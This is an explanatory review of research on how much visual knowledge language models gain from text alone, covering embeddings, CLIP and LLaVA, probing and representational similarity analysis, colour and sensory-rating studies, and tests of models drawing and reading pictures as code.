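# Whether large language models can support visual understanding without pixels

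## Language models, images and the questions to keep apart

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Many such models have learned from text alone, yet they can state that a ripe lemon is yellow or write a program that draws a bicycle. A digital image reaches a computer as pixels, which are small dots of colour stored as numbers. Researchers disagree about how much of visual understanding a language model can support without receiving pixels.

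Part of the disagreement is about what language contains. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes one camp that expects text to make other kinds of data redundant, on the premise that everything in the world that matters to people has been described in words. The opposing camp holds that words alone cannot give genuine understanding. Psychologists were already studying a human version of the problem in the 1980s, in people blind from birth. *Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data* (Chen, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) treats language models as a new way to separate language and vision as sources of knowledge, since an experimenter can remove a system's vision and leave its language in place.

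### How a model learns from text

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). During training the model takes in the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) so that the right token becomes a little more likely. Qwen3's training text ran to about 36 trillion tokens. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, writes the probability that a model gives to a whole text as a product, which for a text of three tokens comes to:

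$$P(w_1 w_2 w_3) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times P(w_3 \mid w_1 w_2)$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To produce text, the model picks the next token using these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

People often write "yellow" near "lemon", and a model that links the two words will predict their sentences better than a model that does not, so training favours the link. Anything a text-only model learns about how lemons look comes from patterns like this in text, since nothing in the training procedure deals with appearance directly.

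Inside the model each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that is often thousands of entries long. Successive layers revise the vector in the light of the surrounding words, so "lemon" in a recipe and "lemon" in a complaint about a used car end up with different vectors. Researchers also compute a single embedding for a sentence or a longer text. To compare two embeddings they mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

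$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides that sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. Suppose embeddings had only two entries, with lemon at (3, 4) and lime at (4, 3). The products add up to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. If brick were at (−4, 3), its similarity to lemon would be 0. Similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

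Such a score is easy to overinterpret. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove that the cosine similarities in some simple linear models can be arbitrary, because training does not determine a unique set of values. In other linear models, they depend on the regularisation, a penalty added in training to keep the parameters small. The score also doesn't show why two words are close. "Lemon" and "lime" may be close because both are yellow-green and oval, or because both go into drinks.

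### How pictures join the words

A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into a set of vectors. A common design cuts the image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and maps that list to a vector. Later layers update each vector using information from the other patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 14 by 14 pixel patches yields 256 vectors.

Vectors from a vision encoder are initially unrelated to vectors from a text model. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, puts images and text into one space. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step computes the cosine similarity between every image and every text in a batch of N pairs, which gives an N × N table with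 the true pairs on the diagonal. Training raises the similarities of the N true pairs and lowers the other N² − N, which is why researchers call the method contrastive. With their batches of 32,768 pairs, a single step compares the true pairs with more than a billion false ones. After enough steps, a photograph of a lemon lies near a text that mentions a lemon. To classify a new photograph, CLIP encodes the names of the candidate categories and picks the name whose embedding is closest to the photograph's.

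CLIP scores how well a text fits an image, but it cannot write an answer to a question. For that, engineers usually join a vision encoder to a language model, and the result is the usual form of vision-language model: one that takes both images and text as input. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used about the simplest connector possible. Their system, LLaVA, passes an image $X_v$ through CLIP's vision encoder $g$ and multiplies the output by a matrix $W$:

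$$Z_v = g(X_v), \qquad H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

The multiplication gives each image vector the same number of entries as a word embedding in the language model, so the model can process the image vectors as though they were extra words in the prompt. Liu and colleagues first trained only $W$ on 595,000 captioned images, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen. They then trained $W$ and the language model together on written conversations about images, with the encoder still frozen.

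Newer systems follow the same plan on a larger scale. In Qwen3-VL, described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small network called a merger serves the same purpose as $W$. The team first trained only the merger, on 67 billion tokens, and then trained the encoder, merger and language model together on roughly two trillion more.

Some vision-language models are not built on a finished language model. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) lists recent designs that train the vision encoder from scratch alongside the language model, and others that drop the encoder and feed pixel patches directly into the model. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines native multimodal pre-training as training a single model from scratch on interleaved images and text. Such a model never goes through a text-only stage, so researchers have no version of it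 that shows what it learned from text alone.

### Looking inside: probes and distances

A model's answers and its embeddings are different kinds of evidence about what it has learned. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's embeddings to predict some property. To test for colour, a researcher might collect the embeddings of object names from many sentences, train a linear classifier to predict each object's colour, and test it on sentences not used in training. Training the probe does not change the language model.

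A high score may reflect what the probe learned in training more than what the model encodes. A flexible probe can memorise that "lemon" goes with yellow after seeing the word a few times. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a control in which researchers assign each word a random label, retrain the probe and subtract the second score from the first. If a probe reached 85% on the true colours and 80% on random ones (both figures invented), the difference, called selectivity, would be 5 points, and memorisation could explain most of the 85%. Some researchers also run the probe on a randomised copy of the network, because even random vectors carry information that a classifier can exploit.

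A probe that passes these controls shows that the colour is recoverable from the embedding, but the model's own predictions may not depend on that information. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing neural networks, classes probing as correlational evidence.

Comparing a language model with a vision model requires a different method, because the entries in one model's vectors don't correspond to those in the other's, and the vectors may have different numbers of entries. Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they tried to relate brain recordings to computer models. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) addressed it in *Representational similarity analysis*, which introduced the method of that name (RSA). RSA measures the distances between vectors within each model, then compares those distances across models. Guassi Moreira and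 Silvers (2025), in *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, explain it with two cities. Madison, Wisconsin, is far smaller than São Paulo, but one can measure the distances between the city hall, the airport and the art museum in each city, then check whether the patterns match.

This example uses four items: a lemon, a lime, a tennis ball and a brick. They form six pairs. For each pair, the language model supplies the distance between the two words, and the vision model supplies the distance between photographs of the two items. All the numbers in the example are invented.

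| Pair | Distance in the language model | Distance in the vision model |
|---|---|---|
| lemon, lime | 1 | 3 |
| lemon, tennis ball | 7 | 2 |
| lemon, brick | 9 | 9 |
| lime, tennis ball | 7 | 4 |
| lime, brick | 9 | 9 |
| tennis ball, brick | 9 | 9 |

RSA correlates the two columns. The language model's distances average 7 and the vision model's average 6. Subtracting the averages leaves (−6, 0, 2, 0, 2, 2) and (−3, −4, 3, −2, 3, 3). The products of matching entries add up to 36, the squares to 48 and 56, and so the correlation is

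$$r = \frac{36}{\sqrt{48 \times 56}} \approx 0.69$$

Much of the agreement between the two models comes from both placing the brick far from everything else. They differ on the tennis ball, which the vision model places closer to the lemon than it places the lime. Doubling every distance in one column would leave the agreement score of 0.69 unchanged.

Representational similarity analysis needs only distances, so Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend it for comparing brains, behaviour and computational models. A newer measure, the mutual nearest-neighbour score, measures only how many of an item's closest neighbours two models share.

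### Five questions

Someone who wonders whether a language model can do without pixels may have any of five questions in mind.

1. What has the model learned from text about how things look? This is general knowledge, tied to no particular picture. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) gathers several studies of this kind. One compares a language model's embeddings with a standard map of colours, and another has language models write code that draws a described image.
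2. Can text replace a particular image? A model might have learned a great deal about lemons and still need to be told that the one in this photograph is cut in half. Chen and colleagues gave a language model the tags attached to a photograph on the website Flickr, with the answer deleted wherever it appeared, and had the model name the category.
3. Can text replace training images? A classifier ordinarily learns a category from labelled photographs. With CLIP, a name or a written description of the category can do that job. The system still receives the pixels of the photograph it has to classify, and what the text replaces is the set of examples.
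4. Do language models and vision models organise things alike? RSA and the mutual nearest-neighbour score address this one. Koepke and colleagues point to a complication: one image has many valid captions and one caption fits many images, so a comparison that gives each image a single caption has already simplified the problem.
5. Does text training give a head start when images come later? *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) uses the term visual prior for what a model brings from text to visual tasks. Here the model does receive images in the end, and the issue is how much its earlier reading helps.

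The answers to these questions can differ. A model may describe the plumage of every finch correctly and still misidentify a finch because the caption leaves out its plumage. A language model's distances between categories could all match a vision model's, and the language model would still be unable to identify the bird in a particular photograph. Quick adaptation to images is also ambiguous, because it might come from what a language model has learned about appearances or from its existing ability to follow instructions and reason about any input.

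### What "without pixels" leaves in

A strictly text-only language model receives no images in training or in use. Researchers have sometimes had to use models that may not meet both conditions. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 because the version available to them accepted only text, but they noted that it may also have learned from images. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) supports that suspicion, because it describes the same training process for GPT-4 and for GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, beginning with next-word prediction on text and image data. CLIP's text encoder more clearly falls outside the strict definition, since it accepts only text but learned to represent it by matching it to images.

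The distinction matters in practice because training on images can change how a model answers text-only questions, as *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports. GPT-4's performance is therefore poor evidence about what text alone can teach. It is better evidence about whether tags can replace a photograph, since the model did not have the photograph during the test, though the same photograph might have been in its training data.

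Text depends partly on sight. Most people who wrote that lemons are yellow had seen lemons. An image description depends on sight more, because someone or something had to look at that particular image first. To train LLaVA, Liu and colleagues used a text-only version of GPT-4 to write conversations about photographs. They gave it captions and lists of boxes, such as the word "person" followed by four numbers that specify a rectangle around that person. GPT-4 received no pixels, but people had already looked at the photographs, decided what to mention and drawn the rectangles.

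Some of the text used to train a strictly text-only model may have passed through a vision encoder. To enlarge Qwen3's training data, the Qwen Team used a vision-language model to extract text from a large collection of PDF-like documents and a language model to clean it up, which produced trillions of tokens. Because the vision-language model was used to read print, Qwen3 probably learned little more about how lemons look than it would have from the same pages typed out by hand.

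## What models trained on text know about how things look

Colour is the easiest part of appearance to test, because psychologists have measured how people see it. CIELAB, a standard map of colour, has one axis for lightness, one between red and green, and one between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours on the map corresponds to how different they look to people. If a text-only language model arranged its colour words roughly as CIELAB arranges the colours, it would have recovered part of the structure of colour vision without receiving an image.

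### Colour words and the colour map

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) made this comparison with BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three text-only models that are tiny by current standards. The researchers located the words on the map using a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples. The main test used the 18 most common names, each placed at the average position of the samples that people had given that name. The researchers got an embedding for each word by running the models on sentences such as "the skirt is red" and averaging the results.

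They then applied representational similarity analysis to the 153 pairs that the 18 words form. The agreement score was Kendall's τ, which takes two pairs at a time and checks whether the model and the map agree on which pair is more alike. With C for the number of agreements and D for the number of disagreements, and leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which means it agreed on about 62% of the comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The match is weak but probably not luck, since it stopped being significant when the researchers shuffled the colours. FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23, so a much simpler system could pick up most of the same signal.

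A different test produced figures that look far better, but they are weaker evidence about BERT than they seem. Abdou and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict each colour sample's CIELAB coordinates from the embeddings of the names people had given it. With BERT's embeddings, the share of variance explained was up to 0.76 higher than with shuffled coordinates. However, the input for each sample was an average of word vectors, weighted by how many people had used each word, so samples that people named similarly got similar inputs whatever the vectors were. People's naming choices could therefore have supplied much of the colour information. Vectors built from counts of how often words occur together scored between 0.70 and 0.72 on the same test, which fits that explanation.

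Model size made a difference. In the similarity analysis, the best layer of the smallest BERT scored 0.08, compared with 0.24 for the largest. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched the map less well, presumably because those phrases don't describe how anything looks.

### Asking a model to compare colours

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two stimuli were on a scale from 0 to 1. The stimuli were colours, pitches, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and timbres, all described in text. Colours were written as hex codes, such as #FF0000 for pure red. Each prompt included three example pairs with human ratings, and the researchers averaged ten answers per pair.

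GPT-4's ratings of how similar 14 colours are to each other correlated with people's ratings at 0.89, and a map drawn from its ratings reproduced the colour wheel. The best correlations in the other domains ranged from 0.42 for timbre to 0.92 for pitch.

The colour figure deserves less weight because the human ratings came from a classic study that may well have been in the training text, and because a model can partly match them by comparing the numbers in two hex codes. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the pitch result, because those human ratings were new.

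GPT-4 may have learned from images as well as text, but Marjieh and colleagues found little sign that images had helped it judge colour. Images should have improved its colour judgments more than its pitch judgments, yet GPT-4 beat the average of the two older models by 0.15 on colour and by 0.16 on both pitch and taste.

The same researchers had the models choose names for 330 colours from a list of 15, in English and in Russian. Russian has separate everyday words for dark and light blue, and GPT-4 used both when the prompt was in Russian. In English, its choices scored 0.59 for agreement with people's, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The choices of participants in an earlier laboratory experiment scored 0.73 against those of the same people. GPT-4 overused turquoise, which was its main choice for 46 colours, compared with 15 for people.

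People also connect colours with things that have no typical colour, or no appearance at all, such as justice. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024) had GPT-4 rate how strongly each of 70 concepts goes with each of 71 colours, and compared the 4,970 ratings with those of 720 people. The correlation averaged 0.67 across concepts, while ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at 0.93. Correlations for individual concepts ranged from 0.08 to 0.93. GPT-4 came close to the level of agreement among people for "lion" but fell well short of it for "boat".

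Mukherjee and colleagues also suggest how a model could learn such fine distinctions from text. Training data includes the source code of web pages, where hex codes appear near the words that the page displays. This code is text written to control a screen, and it specifies colours far more exactly than ordinary prose does.

### Why yellow bananas are rare in print

People seldom state the obvious in ordinary prose, a further problem that researchers call reporting bias. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that "green banana" appears about 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. A model that copied those counts would predict that bananas are more often green than yellow.

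To measure the effect, Paik and colleagues asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 basic colours. Their dataset, CoDa, includes 198 objects with one typical colour, such as carrots and spinach. Writers have the least reason to mention the colour of these objects. In Google's books, a colour word came directly before the name of such an object 5.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for objects that can be any colour, such as shirts and cars.

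Paik and colleagues then had GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT complete sentences such as "Most bananas are ...". For objects with one typical colour, the models' colour rankings correlated at 0.40 with people's answers and at 0.63 with the word counts. They concluded that reporting bias inherently limits training on text alone.

That conclusion came from small models. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with GPT-3 and PaLM, a Google model that came in several sizes. The table shows the share of the 198 single-colour objects for which each system chose the right colour.

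| System | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts in Google's books | none | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa | 335 million | 42.9% |
| GPT-3, smallest | about 350 million | 19.7% |
| GPT-3, largest | about 175 billion | 82.3% |
| PaLM, smallest | 8 billion | 53.0% |
| PaLM, middle | 62 billion | 73.2% |
| PaLM, largest | 540 billion | 80.8% |

The five worked examples in the GPT-3 and PaLM prompts account for part of the improvement. Without them, the largest PaLM scored 53.0% and the largest GPT-3 scored 71.2%. RoBERTa also had an advantage, because its score comes from Paik and colleagues, who kept the best of several prompts for each object.

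The larger models' answers also matched the word counts less closely. The smallest PaLM's answers correlated more with the counts (0.61) than with people's judgments (0.51), while the largest PaLM's correlated more with people's judgments (0.63) than with the counts (0.57). Of ten errors by the largest PaLM that Liu and colleagues analysed, only one was a clear mistake, an answer that picnic baskets are red.

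More text with the same bias can still correct the problem because a large model can use long passages. Paik and colleagues counted only colour words directly before an object's name. A recipe might include the instruction to wait until the green bananas have turned yellow, which shows the usual colour of a ripe banana but adds nothing to the count for "yellow banana". Liu and colleagues raise the possibility that the larger models just memorise more of these longer passages. Even so, the models get the colours right, and by 2022 scale had overcome most of the reporting bias for the typical colours of common objects.

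### Ratings of words across the senses

Typical colour is a narrow test because it needs only a one-word answer. Xu and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on a much wider range of properties in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

The study used two large collections of human ratings. The Glasgow norms cover 5,553 English words on nine scales, including how pleasant, familiar and concrete each word is. An average of 33 people rated each word. The Lancaster norms cover 39,707 words. According to *Words that make SENSE* (2026), 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word refers to through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. They also rated actions of the hand or arm, foot or leg, head, torso, and mouth or throat in the same way. An early version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), describes a set of 4,442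 words for the comparison.

The models recovered the non-sensory features of words, but their agreement with people was lower for sensory and motor features. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes this as consistent with the idea that a lack of sensory and bodily experience limits how well models can represent the meanings of concrete words.

The drop is real, but it is less direct evidence about appearance than the colour experiments, because rating how strongly one experiences a lemon by sight is different from describing how it looks. A model could correctly describe lemons as yellow, oval and slightly pitted and still give a rating of 3 where most people give a 5.

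*Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) left the motor ratings out of a similar comparison because the instructions for human raters include pictures of the body parts, which a text-only model can't receive. Some of the sensory gap may also come from how models turn what they have learned into numbers. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the Lancaster ratings substantially improved the models' judgments, although it supplied only examples of human ratings and no sensory experience.

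### Does training on images help with questions in words?

Training on images might fill any gaps left by text and improve a model's answers even to questions that contain no image. *Is BERT Blind?* (Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that it does. The paper compares the text encoders from CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and FLAVA, all trained on images and text, with BERT and other encoders trained on text alone.

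On a list of 52 words with a typical colour, OpenCLIP's encoder chose the right colour 94% of the time and CLIP's 84%. The best text-only encoder, the large version of BERT, scored 49%. On 109 nouns with a typical shape (a wheel is a circle, a corn chip a triangle), OpenCLIP scored 85% and the best text-only encoders 59%. The image-trained encoders weren't better at language in general. When filling in a missing verb from ten options, BERT was right 91% of the time and CLIP 13%, close to guessing.

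The researchers had to test the two groups of models differently. BERT was trained to fill in blanks, so they could give it a sentence with the colour missing and see which word it rated most likely. CLIP can't fill in blanks, so they compared the embedding of the sentence with an empty slot to its embedding with each colour inserted, and took the colour that changed the embedding least. This difference in method probably doesn't explain the result, because Alper and colleagues found that filling in blanks gave better scores wherever a model could do it. They reported each model's score with its best prompt, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

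A more serious difficulty is that CLIP and BERT learned from different text. CLIP's text came with images and often described them. To separate the effect of such text from the effect of the images, Hagström and Johansson (2022), in *What do Models Learn From Training on More Than Text?*, trained BERT further on only the captions and questions about pictures from the datasets of two vision-language models.

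One study tested models on the colours of 109 objects and on 6,541 visual features, such as the fact that cherries have stalks. Training on captions greatly improved BERT, which then performed about as well as the best vision-language model on the visual features test. A vision-language model came first on colour, and a caption-trained BERT came second.

Alper and colleagues partly answer this question. They checked the captions used to train OpenCLIP and concluded that a lack of reporting bias in those captions could not be the main reason for OpenCLIP's advantage. But they did not train a text-only encoder on the same captions, which would have settled the question.

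### The same model before and after images

A cleaner test compares a language model with a vision-language model built from it. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models, including several such pairs, on more than 1,700 items.

One part of their benchmark has 1,400 text-only multiple-choice questions about the senses. Some visual questions are about colour, such as how burgundy differs in hue from red. Others require the reader to imagine a change, such as which way the opening of a 7 faces after a 45-degree turn. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four pairs, where guessing would give 25%.

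| Language model | Vision-language model built from it | All questions, before and after | Visual questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.6 | 38.3 → 41.6 | 32.6 → 35.3 |
| Mistral-7B | LLaVA-1.6 | 43.0 → 45.6 | 31.4 → 35.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.4 → 51.0 | 39.9 → 41.7 |
| Qwen2-72B | Qwen2-VL-72B | 62.3 → 63.9 | 52.8 → 54.5 |

The average gain was 2.3 points on all questions and about 2.7 on the visual ones. All four pairs showed a gain, so images may have helped slightly, but increasing Qwen2 from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters added about 13 points without any images. Qwen-Max, a text-only model, had the highest score of any model on the visual questions, 61%. Seven graduate students scored 85% on them.

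The models did much better on questions about sound, touch, taste and smell than on visual ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 92% of the non-visual questions correctly and 60% of the visual ones. But the non-visual questions mostly ask for comparisons, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, while many of the visual ones require imagining a shape being folded, rotated or cut. The scores therefore don't show that language models know more about smell than about sight. The models did better on the colour questions than on the spatial ones.

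Further training on questions from the benchmark raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 58% to 79%, again without images. On the spatial questions, the model still scored 67%, while people scored 91%.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, had four OpenAI models rate the perceptual strength of 3,611 words from the Lancaster norms. For sight, GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.690. GPT-4o, which can also process audio and video, reached only 0.439. Two groups of ten people agreed with each other at 0.696.

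Lee and colleagues list GPT-4 as a model that takes images, as GPT-4o does, and OpenAI has not disclosed how else the two differ. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of images or show that training on more kinds of input makes a model worse. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4 on sensations inside the body (0.725 against 0.660), which no camera or microphone records. The study does weaken any general claim that models fail on sensory ratings, since GPT-4's ratings for sight were about as close to the human average as one small group of people's ratings were to another's.

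In *A failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen give a model a short program that draws rectangles and trapeziums line by line, and ask it to count how many of each the program draws. The lines come in random order, so the model must work out from the coordinates which ones join and at what angles. A person who sees the finished drawing can count the shapes at a glance.

The researchers compared Qwen2.5 with its vision-language version, and Mistral NeMo with Pixtral, the vision-language model built from it. Both vision-language models did well when given the drawing, but about as badly as the text-only models when given only the program. Worked examples and room to reason step by step did not change that.

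Probes of the models' embeddings gave the same result. The program's embeddings contained some information about the number of shapes, more than those of a randomly initialised network, but training on images added almost none.

### Where the disagreement comes from

These results can be compatible because training on images takes different forms. Both outcomes appear in the study by Yang and colleagues. Another part of their benchmark tests whether a model places a sensory adjective closer to its synonym than to its opposite. CLIP scored highest of any model on visual adjectives, at 75%, ahead of BERT at 70%. On non-visual adjectives, BERT scored 75% and CLIP 65%. Alper and colleagues found the same pattern. Yet the vision-language models built from language models did no better overall on this test than the original language models.

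CLIP's text encoder learns by matching texts to images. If its embedding of "a ripe lemon" carried no information about yellow, it would match the wrong photographs, and training would correct it. Models like LLaVA and Qwen-VL instead start from an already trained language model and learn to answer questions about images they are given. They can get the answers from the images, and nothing in that training requires them to change how they handle the word "lemon" when no image is present.

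The measured benefit of training on images also depends on the text-only model used for comparison. Alper and colleagues compared CLIP with small text-only encoders that did badly on colour, so there was a lot to improve. GPT-3 was already right about most single-colour objects in 2022, so images could add less to the larger language models in later studies. Those studies also used harder questions. Captioned photographs can teach a model that corn chips are triangular, but they seldom show a 7 rotated by 45 degrees.

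Singh, He and Linzen tested whether the training method was the obstacle. They gave one copy of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model a drawing, and gave a second copy only the program that produced it. The second copy learned to reproduce the internal vectors that the first had computed from the drawing. Neither copy received instructions to count shapes during this training.

The second copy usually counted shapes from the program better than either the original vision-language model or its text-only counterpart. It trained on drawings with at most four shapes, and the improvement carried over to drawings with as many as eight. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples, and the experiment covers a single artificial task. Still, it shows that text training had not taught the model everything useful for this task, and that what a model computes from images can improve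 how it handles words if the model is trained directly to do this.

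## Pictures and scenes written as code, characters or numbers

Singh, He and Linzen could test text-only models on drawings because a program can specify a drawing completely. A grid of characters or a list of pixel values can also do this. All three formats are text, but the amount a model must work out from them differs greatly.

### One rectangle in three forms

Take a picture five dots wide and four dots high, white except for a black rectangle in the middle. SVG (scalable vector graphics), a common format for icons, stores a picture as drawing instructions. In SVG the rectangle takes one line:

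```
<rect x="1" y="1" width="3" height="2" fill="black"/>
```

As a grid of characters, with a full stop for each white dot and a hash sign for each black one, the picture looks like this:

```
.....
.###.
.###.
.....
```

As a list of pixel values, with 255 for white and 0 for black, it becomes:

```
255 255 255 255 255 255 0 0 0 255 255 0 0 0 255 255 255 255 255 255
```

The SVG line gives the shape, position, size and colour directly, so a model can read off the answers to most questions about the rectangle. SVG code is often less explicit. The line `<path d="M1 1h3v2h-3z"/>` describes the same rectangle as the route of a pen that starts at (1, 1), moves right 3, down 2 and left 3, then returns to the start. The word "rectangle" doesn't appear, so the model has to work out the shape from the moves.

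A person sees the rectangle in the grid at once because the rows sit on top of each other. A language model receives the rows as a single sequence, where the rectangle's two left-hand corners are six characters apart, counting the line break. It has to work out that one is directly above the other.

The list keeps the exact value of every dot, which matters for photographs, since nobody can write a photograph as a few named shapes. But the list has no line breaks. Twenty values could make four rows of five or five rows of four, and in rows of four the rectangle falls apart:

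```
....
..##
#..#
##..
....
```

The list itself contains a clue to the right width. The second run of zeros starts five values after the first, as it would if each row were five dots wide. Neighbouring rows of a real picture also tend to be similar, so a model that can detect this kind of repetition could recover the layout.

### Drawing, recognising and correcting

In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by asking each model to write programs that draw pictures, in one of four programming languages. The requested pictures ranged from simple arrangements of shapes to common objects and whole scenes described in photo captions. The researchers ran the programs and used CLIP to rank the correct caption for each picture against other captions in the same category. The resulting scores agreed well with human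 judgments.

The models could draw a row of bicycles and a cake shaped like a car. Quality fell as the researchers moved from shapes to scenes. The drawings usually lacked texture, and the models had trouble with precise shapes and with objects that touch. Every model drew digits badly in every programming language.

For the recognition test, Sharma and colleagues had people draw objects and scenes in an app that recorded each step as code. They wanted new drawings because code from the internet often contains comments and variable names that reveal the answer. The models received the code and picked what it depicted from five options, so guessing would give 20%. On the 162 objects, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored 23%, which is hard to tell from luck with so few drawings. On the 113 scenes, GPT-3.5 scored 38% and GPT-4 scored 21%.

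The researchers concluded that models can fail to recognise things that they draw well, the opposite of what we expect from people. This may be partly because a model asked to draw a bicycle can choose the version it knows best and already knows that the two circles are wheels, while a model given someone else's code has to work that out. The comparison is not quite fair, because the models had to recognise people's hurried sketches rather than their own drawings, and the sketches they failed on were mostly unusual depictions.

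Sharma and colleagues also gave a model its own code, told it that the code did not accurately represent the subject, and asked how it could do better. After 20 rounds, GPT-3.5's drawings were nearly as good as GPT-4's and better than the best of 20 separate attempts. The model never received the picture, and the prompt did not mention any particular fault, so the extra detail came from what the model had already learned, only part of which appears in a single drawing.

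### A vision system trained on the drawings

The study's last experiment used the drawings to train a vision network. The researchers collected 80,000 pictures that the language models had drawn and blended them to make 1.3 million training images. After the network had learned from these without labels, the researchers froze it and trained one simple layer on top with labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. The table shows how often the resulting system classified ImageNet photographs correctly.

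| What the network learned from | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random network) | 4.4% |
| Fractals | 23.9% |
| Language models' drawings, leaving out GPT-4's | 33.6% |
| All the language models' drawings | 36.2% |
| Images from thousands of programs written by people | 44.8% |
| Those images mixed with all the language models' drawings | 46.0% |
| Photographs of places | 55.6% |

GPT-4 may have learned from images, but the result does not depend on its drawings, because leaving them out lowered the score by less than three points. The network needed labelled photographs at the end to connect what it had learned with category names, but the random network performed very poorly even with the same photographs.

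It is harder to say how much of the 36% comes from knowing what things look like. A network trained on fractals, which depict nothing, still reached 24%. Abstract, richly textured images made by human-written programs gave better results than the language models' drawings of actual objects. A network can evidently learn a lot that is useful for photographs from images with no objects in them. Adding the drawings to the richly textured images raised the score by only 1.2 points. *Understanding the visual knowledge of language models*, MIT CSAIL's own account of the study, presents the system as better than those trained on other computer-generated images, but that is true only when the drawings are combined with the textured images.

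### Vector graphics since then

In *Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a much larger recognition test from 1,085 SVG drawings. GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions from the rendered images, and people checked the questions. The tested models had to answer from the code alone.

Questions about colour were the easiest, and questions about what the whole drawing depicts were among the hardest. Llama 3.1-405B, the best open model, got 82% of the colour questions right and 38% of the questions about what the drawing depicts, where guessing would give 25%. Colours are written in the code, although the model still has to find the part each one belongs to, while what the drawing depicts usually isn't written there. When the researchers converted handwritten digits to SVG, GPT-4o did no better than chance at naming them, though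 people can easily read the finished pictures.

Code can also work better than an image. Qiu and colleagues made a picture that resembled a famous optical illusion in which two equal circles appear to differ in size, but they made one circle obviously larger. OpenAI's o1 answered incorrectly when given the image but correctly when given the code, which states the sizes as numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same weakness with a different illusion. These are only two examples, but they fit the general pattern that code makes measurements easy to read and overall shape difficult to work out.

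A year later, *SVGenius* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) sorted 300 real icons into three levels of difficulty, based on how many paths and control points their code had and how complex its commands were. One set of questions covered visible features such as colours, shapes, positions and numbers of parts, and another covered what the icon means or what someone would use it for. Guessing would again give 25% accuracy.

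| Model | Visible features: easy, medium, hard | Meaning: easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only) | 74%, 55%, 44% | 74%, 72%, 56% |
| GPT-4o | 83%, 36%, 42% | 68%, 57%, 64% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80%, 47%, 33% | 78%, 66%, 71% |

DeepSeek-R1 has no vision encoder, yet it was competitive with the two models that accept images and scored highest of the three on the visible features of hard icons. There were probably only about 45 hard questions of each kind, judging by the scores, so small differences mean little, but the drop from easy to hard questions is too large to attribute to the small sample.

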